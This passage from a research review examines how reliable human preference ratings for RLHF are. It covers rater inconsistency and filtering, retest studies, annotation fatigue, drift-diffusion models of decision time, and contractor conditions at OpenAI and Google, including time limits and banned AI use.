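The three equivalent pairs give a fairer measure. On these, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

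Whether two prompts are equivalent is a matter of judgment. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so raters as a group thought the second less harmful, perhaps because maximising power sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know reactors. Another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, had almost equal averages of 48 and 49, but 22% of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. Some scored the second prompt higher and others scored it lower, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the averages.

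### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In the paper's best-known result, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures need correcting, and "inconsistent" has a different meaning here.

For this analysis Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

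inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

Suppose a theme contains five prompts, from a harmless question about school records to a request for help with stalking. One rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which has a variance of 1,000. If the expected variance of five randomly picked scores from that rater is 900, the ratio is 1.1. Another rater with the same baseline gives 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80. The variance is 17.5 and the ratio is 0.02. The first rater counts as far less consistent under this formula, but may simply be better at telling mild requests from serious ones.

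The researchers divided raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Since the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To get the verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The total is 28 prompts, or just under 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Panels from randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals to expect without selecting for consistency.

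Ghafouri and colleagues find that inconsistent raters are more permissive, and conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise. Their formula for inconsistency may produce part of that link. A permissive person might give high scores only to the worst prompts in each theme, which would spread out their scores and make them look inconsistent. Having raters score the same prompts twice would show whether permissive raters contradict themselves more often.

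### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of AI memory, included planned repeat judgments. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Chose the same side again | Rate |
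|---|---|---|
| One answer "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| One answer "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than most raters to have a real preference. But about a third of their choices changed when they were asked again. Some of the 24 changes may be moves to a tie rather than reversals, because the screen also offered "about the same". Strong preferences look more stable than weak ones, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but with so few judgments the difference could be chance (a rough calculation gives p = 0.17).

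### Agreement between people answers a different question

Early RLHF projects mostly published how often different people agreed. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed 63% of the time, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the 50 participants matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 56.1% of the time. None of these figures measures how often one person would repeat a choice.

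Suppose a large group of raters compares answers A and B, and 80% of their choices favour A. Two very different groups could produce that result.

| Group | Two people agree | One person repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| Four in five always pick A, one in five always pick B | 68% | 100% |

Suppose everyone in one group picks response A over response B 80% of the time, while in a second group 80% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both groups, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More judgments will better measure the weak preference that the first group shares. Because the second group contains a minority that will never like A, a developer might want to build it a chatbot that adapts to each user, but this would achieve nothing for the first group.

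More data of the usual kind doesn't help. Another position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that when subgroups disagree, no number of pooled comparisons can reveal who prefers what. Pooled results can also look very dependable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and got nearly the same preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. Both groups in the table would pass the same split-half check if they were large enough.

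### Weak preferences and the cost of filtering

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a preference. If someone picks A 80% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the remaining 20% indicates how close the two answers are. That person would repeat a choice 68% of the time, the same rate as in the memory study.

A 68% repeat rate could come from weak preferences on every pair or from a mixture that is mostly non-attitudes. If people were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, they would repeat 36% + 32% = 68% of their choices. A developer can't distinguish these cases by repeating each question once, or even twice, because all three judgments would match 52% of the time in both cases. With four judgments, all would match 41% of the time for weak preferences and 44% for the mixture, and a developer would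 need a great many pairs to detect so small a gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object to treating every inconsistency as a weak preference, because some answers contain no preference and others depend on the wording or the order of the options. Changes between answers can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, often starting the same role one step earlier or later. A single consistency score for the whole task would have hidden this pattern.

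Filtering raters can also remove opinions. In PluriHarms, a filter based on the inconsistency ratio would discard the more permissive half of the raters and make the verdicts stricter. The filter wouldn't obviously exclude one demographic group, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted a rater's ratio.

A chatbot with a higher average score may still leave some people worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose a chatbot for everyone. All-white groups tended to pick models that scored better with the population as a whole than the models representative groups picked, but non-white people ended up worse off.

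Difficult cases are also at risk, because people waver most when two answers are close. The memory study dropped its "slightly better" judgments before testing its reward model, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons with a preferred side. The model then predicted 72.8% of people's choices correctly, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on the closer pairs. Close pairs also matter in training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward model's signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

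Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could give inconsistent answers less weight instead of deleting them, but say nobody yet knows whether either approach would produce a better reward model.

### What each check can find

Each check below tests for a different cause, so it should change only one thing. If a person sees a pair again with new wording and in the opposite order, either change could explain a different answer.

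| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item unchanged | Random answers or unsettled views | A mistake the rater makes every time |
| Reword an item | Answers that follow the wording | Real differences the designer overlooked |
| Offer "no preference" | Choices people make only because they must | People who use it to save effort |
| Randomise the order | A habit of favouring one position | Anything that doesn't depend on position |

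For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They say 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency, but the estimate is rough. With 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, and a cut-off of 70% would wrongly reject about one such rater in 11. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation dataset, included five hidden repeats in each survey of 630 items. Five repeats can help measure a whole group's consistency, but they are far too few for deciding whom to exclude. Spacing also matters, because an answer that changes between the start and end of a session may reflect tiredness.

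Researchers can also reword the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study with ten raters found a similar drop of 0.07.

A "no preference" button lets raters answer truthfully when they have no view. If many raters press it for the same item, the item or the criterion is probably unclear. A rater who presses it for everything may be avoiding work. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising people for using it, since that would push raters back to guessing.

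An option's position can strongly affect whether people choose it. In an experiment that Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. If software randomly decides which of two answers appears on the left, raters should choose each side about half the time, and a clear departure from that shows that the group favors one side. To find out whether one person favors a side, the developer has to show that person the same pairs in both orders.

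Asking raters to explain their choices can't replace these checks. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and, in 200 cases, secretly swapped the answers, presenting the one they had rejected as their choice. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many justified the answer they had rejected. Some may have noticed and said nothing, and the page didn't show the other answer for comparison. Even so, a rater's fluent explanation is weak evidence that they had a preference before they were asked.

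None of the four checks will identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" when the developer meant "accurate". The developer would have to interview raters about how they understand the criterion, or replace it with narrower questions about accuracy and tone.

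## Fatigue, and what decision time reveals

A rater who judges an answer differently an hour later may be tired. Fatigue is hard to measure because people also learn the task and speed up as they work, and some leave before their work gets worse. Most of the evidence comes from people labelling tweets or pictures, and only a little from people comparing AI answers.

### Agreement over seven batches

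*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken in South Africa and Botswana. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked separately on seven batches of 500. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify, and the software recorded the time of every label.

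Overall kappa was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention. But it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so the figures imply that two students chose the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. Most tweets were negative or neutral, and Cohen's kappa, which accounts for that mix, would fall from roughly 0.90 to 0.48.

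Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which are hard to tell apart when a tweet is ironic. The researchers doubt that the later tweets were harder, because agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised it as Setswana. But neither indicates whether a tweet is ironic, so the later batches may still have contained more ambiguous tweets.

### Runs of identical labels

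Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect "autopilot" labelling, in which a person repeats a label without considering each item, so they measured the average length of an unbroken run of one label. For example, the sequence negative, negative, neutral, negative has three runs, with an average length of 1.33. The average rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, consistently for two students and less clearly for the third. Those two students also produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement fell most.

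A person who considers every tweet carefully will also produce runs. If the tweets come in random order, the expected length is

mean run length = 1 / (1 − Σp²)

Here p is the share of each label, and Σp² is the chance that two neighbouring labels match. The final dataset has 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, which gives an expected length of 1.62. By chance alone, the average in a batch of 500 would fall between about 1.5 and 1.75 95% of the time, so an average of 1.7 is within the range expected by chance.

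An average of 1.9 needs another explanation, which could be a change in the mix of labels. For example, a batch with 5% positive, 35% negative and 60% neutral tweets has an expected length of 1.94. The starting figure is also uncertain because the practice batch was small.

The order of the tweets could produce runs too. If the software showed tweets in the order they were collected, a burst of complaints about one event would give even a careful student a long run of negatives. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't compare the runs with shuffled labels or report the mix in each batch, but they released the labels and times, so other researchers could do both.

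Shuffling a student's labels within a batch changes their order but not how many there are of each. If runs of the same label are longer in the real sequence than in the shuffled one, the cause is either the order of the tweets or autopilot. If all three students have runs over the same tweets, the order of the tweets is the more likely cause. Shuffling would still miss a tired student who chose "neutral" too often at scattered points, because the shuffled labels would contain the same extra neutrals.

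### Working at the same time

Agreement was highest when the three students labelled a tweet at nearly the same time.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The effects of timing and batch are hard to separate. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. So most of the same-minute tweets probably come from early batches, where agreement was high anyway. A fairer test would compare same-minute and day-apart tweets within one batch.

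The kappa of 0.98 also raises doubt about whether the students worked independently. They reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, which would be unlikely if each had worked at their own pace, so they may have been working side by side. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but they could still have talked. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label tweets together online. If the students agreed because they talked, labelling together would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate.

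The researchers also point out that university deadlines fell during the fifth batch and that the seventh ran into the end of the semester. All three students worked through the same batches in the same order, on the same academic calendar. Their tiredness, their deadlines, their memory of the guidelines and the tweets themselves could therefore all have changed together. We also can't tell from three students at one university how common such a decline is. A stronger study would give people the batches in different orders, so that the same tweets came early for some and late for others.

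### Workers who stayed accurate

Older evidence from online workers shows much less decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Over three to nine months, workers described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers.

| Task | Workers analysed | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
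|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means agreement with a majority of other workers. The people checking answers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item. About 7% of those describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions drifted into sentences that were true of almost any picture, which saved effort in a way that accuracy didn't capture.

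The study looked for slow decline over weeks or months. It measured a worker's progress as a percentage of all the tasks they ever did, so someone could tire every afternoon and recover every morning without changing the result. Decline within a session can be quick. In Shahriari and colleagues' study of video descriptions, free-text feedback got worse in the last quarter of a 30-minute session.

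The table also includes only people who completed at least 100 tasks, so it leaves out anyone who got bored and quit early. Suppose 100 raters all start at 90% accuracy, and 40 of them tire and fall to 70%. If everyone stays, the average drops to 82%. If 30 of the tired raters leave, the average of those who remain is 87%, and if all 40 leave, it stays at 90%.

Hata and colleagues' own experiment shows how strongly workers can select themselves by deciding whether to continue. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict (96%) or lenient (70%) accuracy standard for checking picture descriptions, and showed some of them their current rating. Each set of 58 items included three with known answers, and the rating was the share a worker got right among the last 30 such items. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the standard nor seeing the rating affected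 it significantly. But of the 267 workers who saw their rating under the strict standard, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%.

Some of the people who failed the strict standard were probably just unlucky. It allowed one mistake in 30, and a person who is right 95% of the time will make at least two mistakes in about 45% of sets of 30. The known-answer items were also deliberately obvious. One, for example, paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Tiredness that affects only subtle judgments would hardly show up on such items.

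When tired people leave, they stop adding poor labels to the dataset. An employer with fixed shifts can't rely on this, because its raters may have to keep labeling when they're tired.

Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their final accuracy with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. They tested this only on people who completed at least 200 tasks, so the result helps predict how well persistent workers will do, but not who will tire and leave.

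### Short breaks

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested whether short diversions keep people working. They recruited 270 people on Mechanical Turk for three types of task. For each type, one group of 30 worked without breaks, a second occasionally saw a comic, and a third could gamble part of its earnings at fair odds. Pay was equal across the groups. The table converts the published regression coefficients into the average number of tasks each person completed, assuming the model used its standard logarithmic scale.

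| Task | No break | Comic | Gambling game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Matching database entries | 13 | 36 | 17 (not significant) |
| Identifying pictures | 48 | 71 (not significant) | 22 |

Both diversions kept people rating articles for longer, but the game made people quit the quick picture task sooner. The researchers suggest that a break works best when it suits the task, and that even a simple game distracted people from work that took so little effort.

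Breaks slightly improved speed and accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment supports breaks as a way to keep workers, but gives little evidence that they improve labels. A comic may give people a reason to continue without making them less tired.

Many projects schedule breaks anyway. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 memes, annotators worked in blocks of 45–50 minutes with breaks of 10–15 minutes, and labelled about 40–50 memes a day. The daily limit was based on a trial phase, in which annotators reported becoming less attentive beyond it. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) also reports signs of fatigue after an hour. Such schedules are sensible precautions, but these reports don't establish the best session length.

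### A plan to look for shared strain

Fatigue doesn't always reduce agreement, because raters who tire in the same way may shift their judgments together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing preference data for such shifts. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotions while working.

Strain could affect comparisons in two ways. Raters might carry it over from other work, such as moderating violent material, in which case their choices should change after difficult assignments. The comparisons themselves might also involve distressing conversations, and then choices should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

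Shared working conditions also mean that 1,000 raters provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If they work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula gives

effective number of raters = 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

The framework contains definitions, predictions and a plan, but no measurements of raters. Its main prediction about raters is that they will increasingly prefer unconditional emotional validation as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

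The planned pilot study would instead examine how three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, respond to 200 prompts, half of them about trauma or loneliness. It would test whether software can reliably measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The study can't show that tired or distressed people caused those features, partly because another AI, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons for one stage of the model's training.

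A company could run a more direct test by using its own logs to check whether raters' choices change with time on task, after accounting for the topic, the AI model and any changes to the guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that stable choices would weaken their hypothesis.

### How preference affects decision time

Software can also record how long each answer takes, without extra effort from the rater. Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards option A at an average speed m, which represents how strongly the person prefers A. Random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has barriers farther from zero.

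P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero.

| Rater | Barrier a | Drift m | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, clear preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Cautious, weak preference | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Hasty, very strong preference | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Hasty, weak preference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |

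The formula for choices is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2am. Choices alone reveal only the product am, as with β in the Boltzmann model. The cautious rater with a clear preference and the hasty rater with a very strong one both pick A 88% of the time, but the hasty rater is four times as fast. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is m/a. An algorithm can then calculate a and m from this ratio and the product am.

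Decision time is especially useful when people nearly always make the same choice. With a = 1, people choose A 98.2% of the time at a drift of 2 and 99.8% of the time at a drift of 3, rates that are hard to tell apart without a great many answers. The mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.33, respectively.

### Learning from response times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this ratio to find a person's favourite option within a limited total answering time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to real people's choices and response times from three datasets, then used the fitted models to simulate new answers. Using both choices and times led to fewer mistakes than using choices alone. When preferences were weak, the times helped little but did not worsen the results.

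*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to neural-network reward models. Its training formula limits the damage from poor predictions of response times. One test used real prompts and AI-generated pictures, but a program simulated both the choices and the response times.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They compare one rater's answers to similar questions and treat the faster ones as signs of stronger preferences. If a rater takes 4 seconds over one pair and 11 seconds over another, training encourages the reward model to predict a larger gap for the 4-second pair, without specifying how much larger. The method doesn't compare one rater's times with another's, so a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

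With simulated decision times, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the standard Bradley-Terry method. It performed poorly with real times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The researchers suggest that the recorded times also included time spent answering follow-up questions about the strength of the preference and the reasons for it, which could hide the time spent choosing.

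Agreement among the four raters who judged each MultiPref comparison was a better sign of how strong a preference was. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not significant.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. With a = 1, about 52% of choices favour A, but the average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.25, which favours B. Choices alone don't show this, but response times help reveal it because the people who strongly prefer B answer about twice as fast.

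The researchers tested the method on real choices and decision times from 98 people who answered simple questions about whether to take a smaller payment today or a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the group's preferences with the average of estimates made separately for each person. On a scale where 1 means the two estimates point in exactly the same direction, the method reached about 0.998, a small gain over using choices alone, which levelled off at 0.993–0.994.

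| Work | Source of the times | Result of adding times |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated from models fitted to real people | Fewer mistakes |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | More accurate rewards |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial data | Simulated | Less data needed |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Real, from chatbot comparisons | Poor performance |
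| Echenique and colleagues | Real, from choices about money | Slightly better estimate |

Only one of these tests used real response times from comparisons of AI answers, and it was the only one in which the method failed. The method may still work on a simpler screen, but success with simulated times doesn't show that it will, because the simulations build in the link between speed and preference.

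### Fast or careless, slow or tired

A fast answer may mean that the rater has a strong preference or hasn't read the options. The hasty rater with a weak preference in the earlier table takes 0.25 time units on average and picks A only 55% of the time. An algorithm that assumes a = 1 for everyone would estimate a drift of about 4 from that time, which implies near-certainty. Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Fatigue or an employer's time limit could change it within a session.

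Practice also makes people faster. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats each person's first 25 tweets separately from the next 25 because labelling times fall early in a session. Among the Setswana students, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Their speed increased most between the first two full batches, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The students labelled tweets at nearly the same speed whether or not they agreed on them.

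Slow answers are just as ambiguous. The two options may be close, the text may be long, or the rater may be tired or interrupted. DxHF's users, for example, took longer per judgment but also had more to look at. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks, the time people need before they begin to decide may depend on the text. A method that treats this time as constant could count the extra time spent reading a long text as evidence of a weak preference.

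Items with known answers can help separate these causes. Suppose a developer includes easy pairs with a drift of 3 and hard ones with a drift of 0.2. A cautious rater with a barrier of 1 gets 99.8% of the easy pairs right and takes three times as long on the hard ones. A very hasty rater with a barrier of 0.25 gets only 82% of the easy pairs right and takes less than a fifth longer on the hard ones. A rater's quick answers are therefore more believable if the rater is accurate on easy items and slows down on hard ones.

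These items should appear at random points in the session. If a rater's accuracy on them falls towards the end, tiredness is a likely cause. A rater who gets faster but stays accurate is more likely to be benefiting from practice. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of practice items at the start of each batch. This could reveal a change in how people apply the labels, but it would miss tiredness that builds up later in the batch.

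Comparing each rater only with themselves removes differences in reading speed between people, but one person's caution can still change during a session. A developer could therefore compare answers to texts of similar length from the same part of a session. ResponseRank can group answers this way, although smaller groups leave fewer answers to compare. The software should also record the time of the choice, before any follow-up questions.

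When the question is a matter of taste, a developer can show a rater some pairs again. If the rater's quick choices usually stay the same while the slow ones often change, speed probably gives some indication of how strong that rater's preferences are. If quick choices change just as often, the developer has little reason to use that rater's decision times in training.

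## Paid contractors: time limits, checks and banned AI use

A rater's speed can also depend on the employer's rules. Contractors who judge AI answers for OpenAI and Google work under time limits and are scored on quality, and OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI. These rules are part of the protocol, just as the instructions are.

### OpenAI's contractors

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, draws on leaked documents and interviews. It reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also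 uses human reviewers.

These contractors apply OpenAI's standard rather than simply reporting which reply they like. Many people enjoy flattery, so a contractor may have to mark down a pleasant reply because it breaks the standard. Checking their work is therefore more reasonable than checking a matter of taste, provided they understand the standard.

In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) found that some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and that employers had dismissed several people for using AI. Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. According to an internal document, these reviewers may not use automated AI detectors, because the tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI for their own comments, even to correct grammar or translate,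 or tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

One contractor who admitted using AI said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

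This evidence comes from documents and a few anonymous interviews. It shows that dismissals happen, but not what share of contractors use AI or what share of accusations are wrong.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One rater usually has little effect on a large dataset's overall average, but an individual label may depend on very few people. Suppose three raters judge each pair, the majority decides, and a careful rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. Three careful raters get the right result in 90% of cases. If one of them starts guessing, the figure falls to 80%, and if that person always picks the answer they think is worse, to 70%.

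### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

In 2025 the *Guardian* reported on people in the United States who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. According to Futurism, thousands of these raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said she felt pressure to work faster while handling medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises Bloomberg's earlier interviews with contractors who worked on Bard, Gemini's predecessor. They reviewed its answers at high speed for as little as $14 an hour.

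Google told the *Guardian* that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Poor ratings can still do damage if a company uses them to decide which version of a system to release.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives more detail about such conditions. The Alphabet workers' union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers for it between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey also covered other jobs, such as content moderation.

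Of the 69% who had to meet an estimated time per task, more than half said the time was often too short for accurate work. One rater at Telus, another Google contractor, said they had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Raters working under that limit are likely to miss a violation in the second hour, even if they all agree with each other.

Time limits can also affect which items people judge. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skip a task or pass it on because the time limit is too short. If those tasks are longer or harder than average and nobody else completes them, the finished data will contain too many easy cases.

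A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, described having two hours to make an AI misbehave and earning nothing if it didn't. This rule gives workers a reason to look for easy failures and report doubtful ones. It also leaves them unpaid for careful attempts in which the AI behaves well, though developers need those results too.

Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The report's headline figure is that 87% regularly receive tasks they lack adequate training for, but in the detailed answers only 46% said this happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said at least once a month.

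AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training can judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is clear, but not whether the dose is right. If the software stores only an overall score, the developer can't tell that nobody checked the dose. Separate questions about clarity and accuracy, each with a "can't judge" option, would preserve that information.

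### Measuring AI use

The best available measurements of AI use come from online survey workers, who may behave differently from vetted contractors. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise text. Xu and Malkin measured AI use in a survey about drones and privacy that 250 people took in July and August 2025 (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Their software flagged people who repeatedly copied and pasted text in a suspicious way, or who admitted using AI.

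It flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, though both groups took the same survey and had approval rates above 98%. These are estimates, because the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts. The platforms differ so much that neither figure can be used to estimate AI use among OpenAI's contractors.

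Xu and Malkin also tested two ways to discourage AI use. When they asked a different group of 50 people on Prolific not to use it, the software flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 who received no such request. The difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. But 29.4% of the responses were now poor in another way, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

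Secret AI use could damage preference data more than guessing does. In the survey, answers from suspected AI users were more alike in meaning than other people's. If many raters submit the same model's judgments as their own, they will tend to agree, and the developer will mistake that model's bias for a human preference. If raters use an authorised assistant instead, the developer knows which judgments had help and can measure the assistant's effect.

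### Estimating how carefully someone works

An employer can't see whether a contractor thought about an answer or just clicked. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who judges each pair of responses carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. The employer tries to estimate η from a sample of the work.

One way to check a rater's work is to compare their choices with an expert's. This works poorly when the two answers are of similar quality, because careful people disagree about those too. If 70% of careful raters prefer answer A, and the expert would also pick A 70% of the time, a careful rater agrees with the expert in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a rater who guesses agrees in 50%.

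The other method shows the rater some pairs twice:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices.

| What the employer compares | Match if careful | Match if guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice on a close pair (70/30) | 58% | 50% |
| Expert's choice on a clear pair (95/5) | 90.5% | 50% |
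| Rater's own earlier choice | 95% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to judge that person's effort reliably. For someone who rates 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo roughly 10% to 50% of a week's work. They calculate that using repeated items would usually require fewer checks.

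That advantage depends on δ, which the researchers chose rather than measured in people. Participants in the October 2026 memory study repeated only 68% of their choices. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives η = (2 × 0.68 − 1)/0.9 = 0.4, which would mean they were careful on only 40% of the pairs. But many may have been careful and had weak preferences. An employer who set δ too low would punish people for finding a close choice difficult.

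### Pay per task and pay with a bonus

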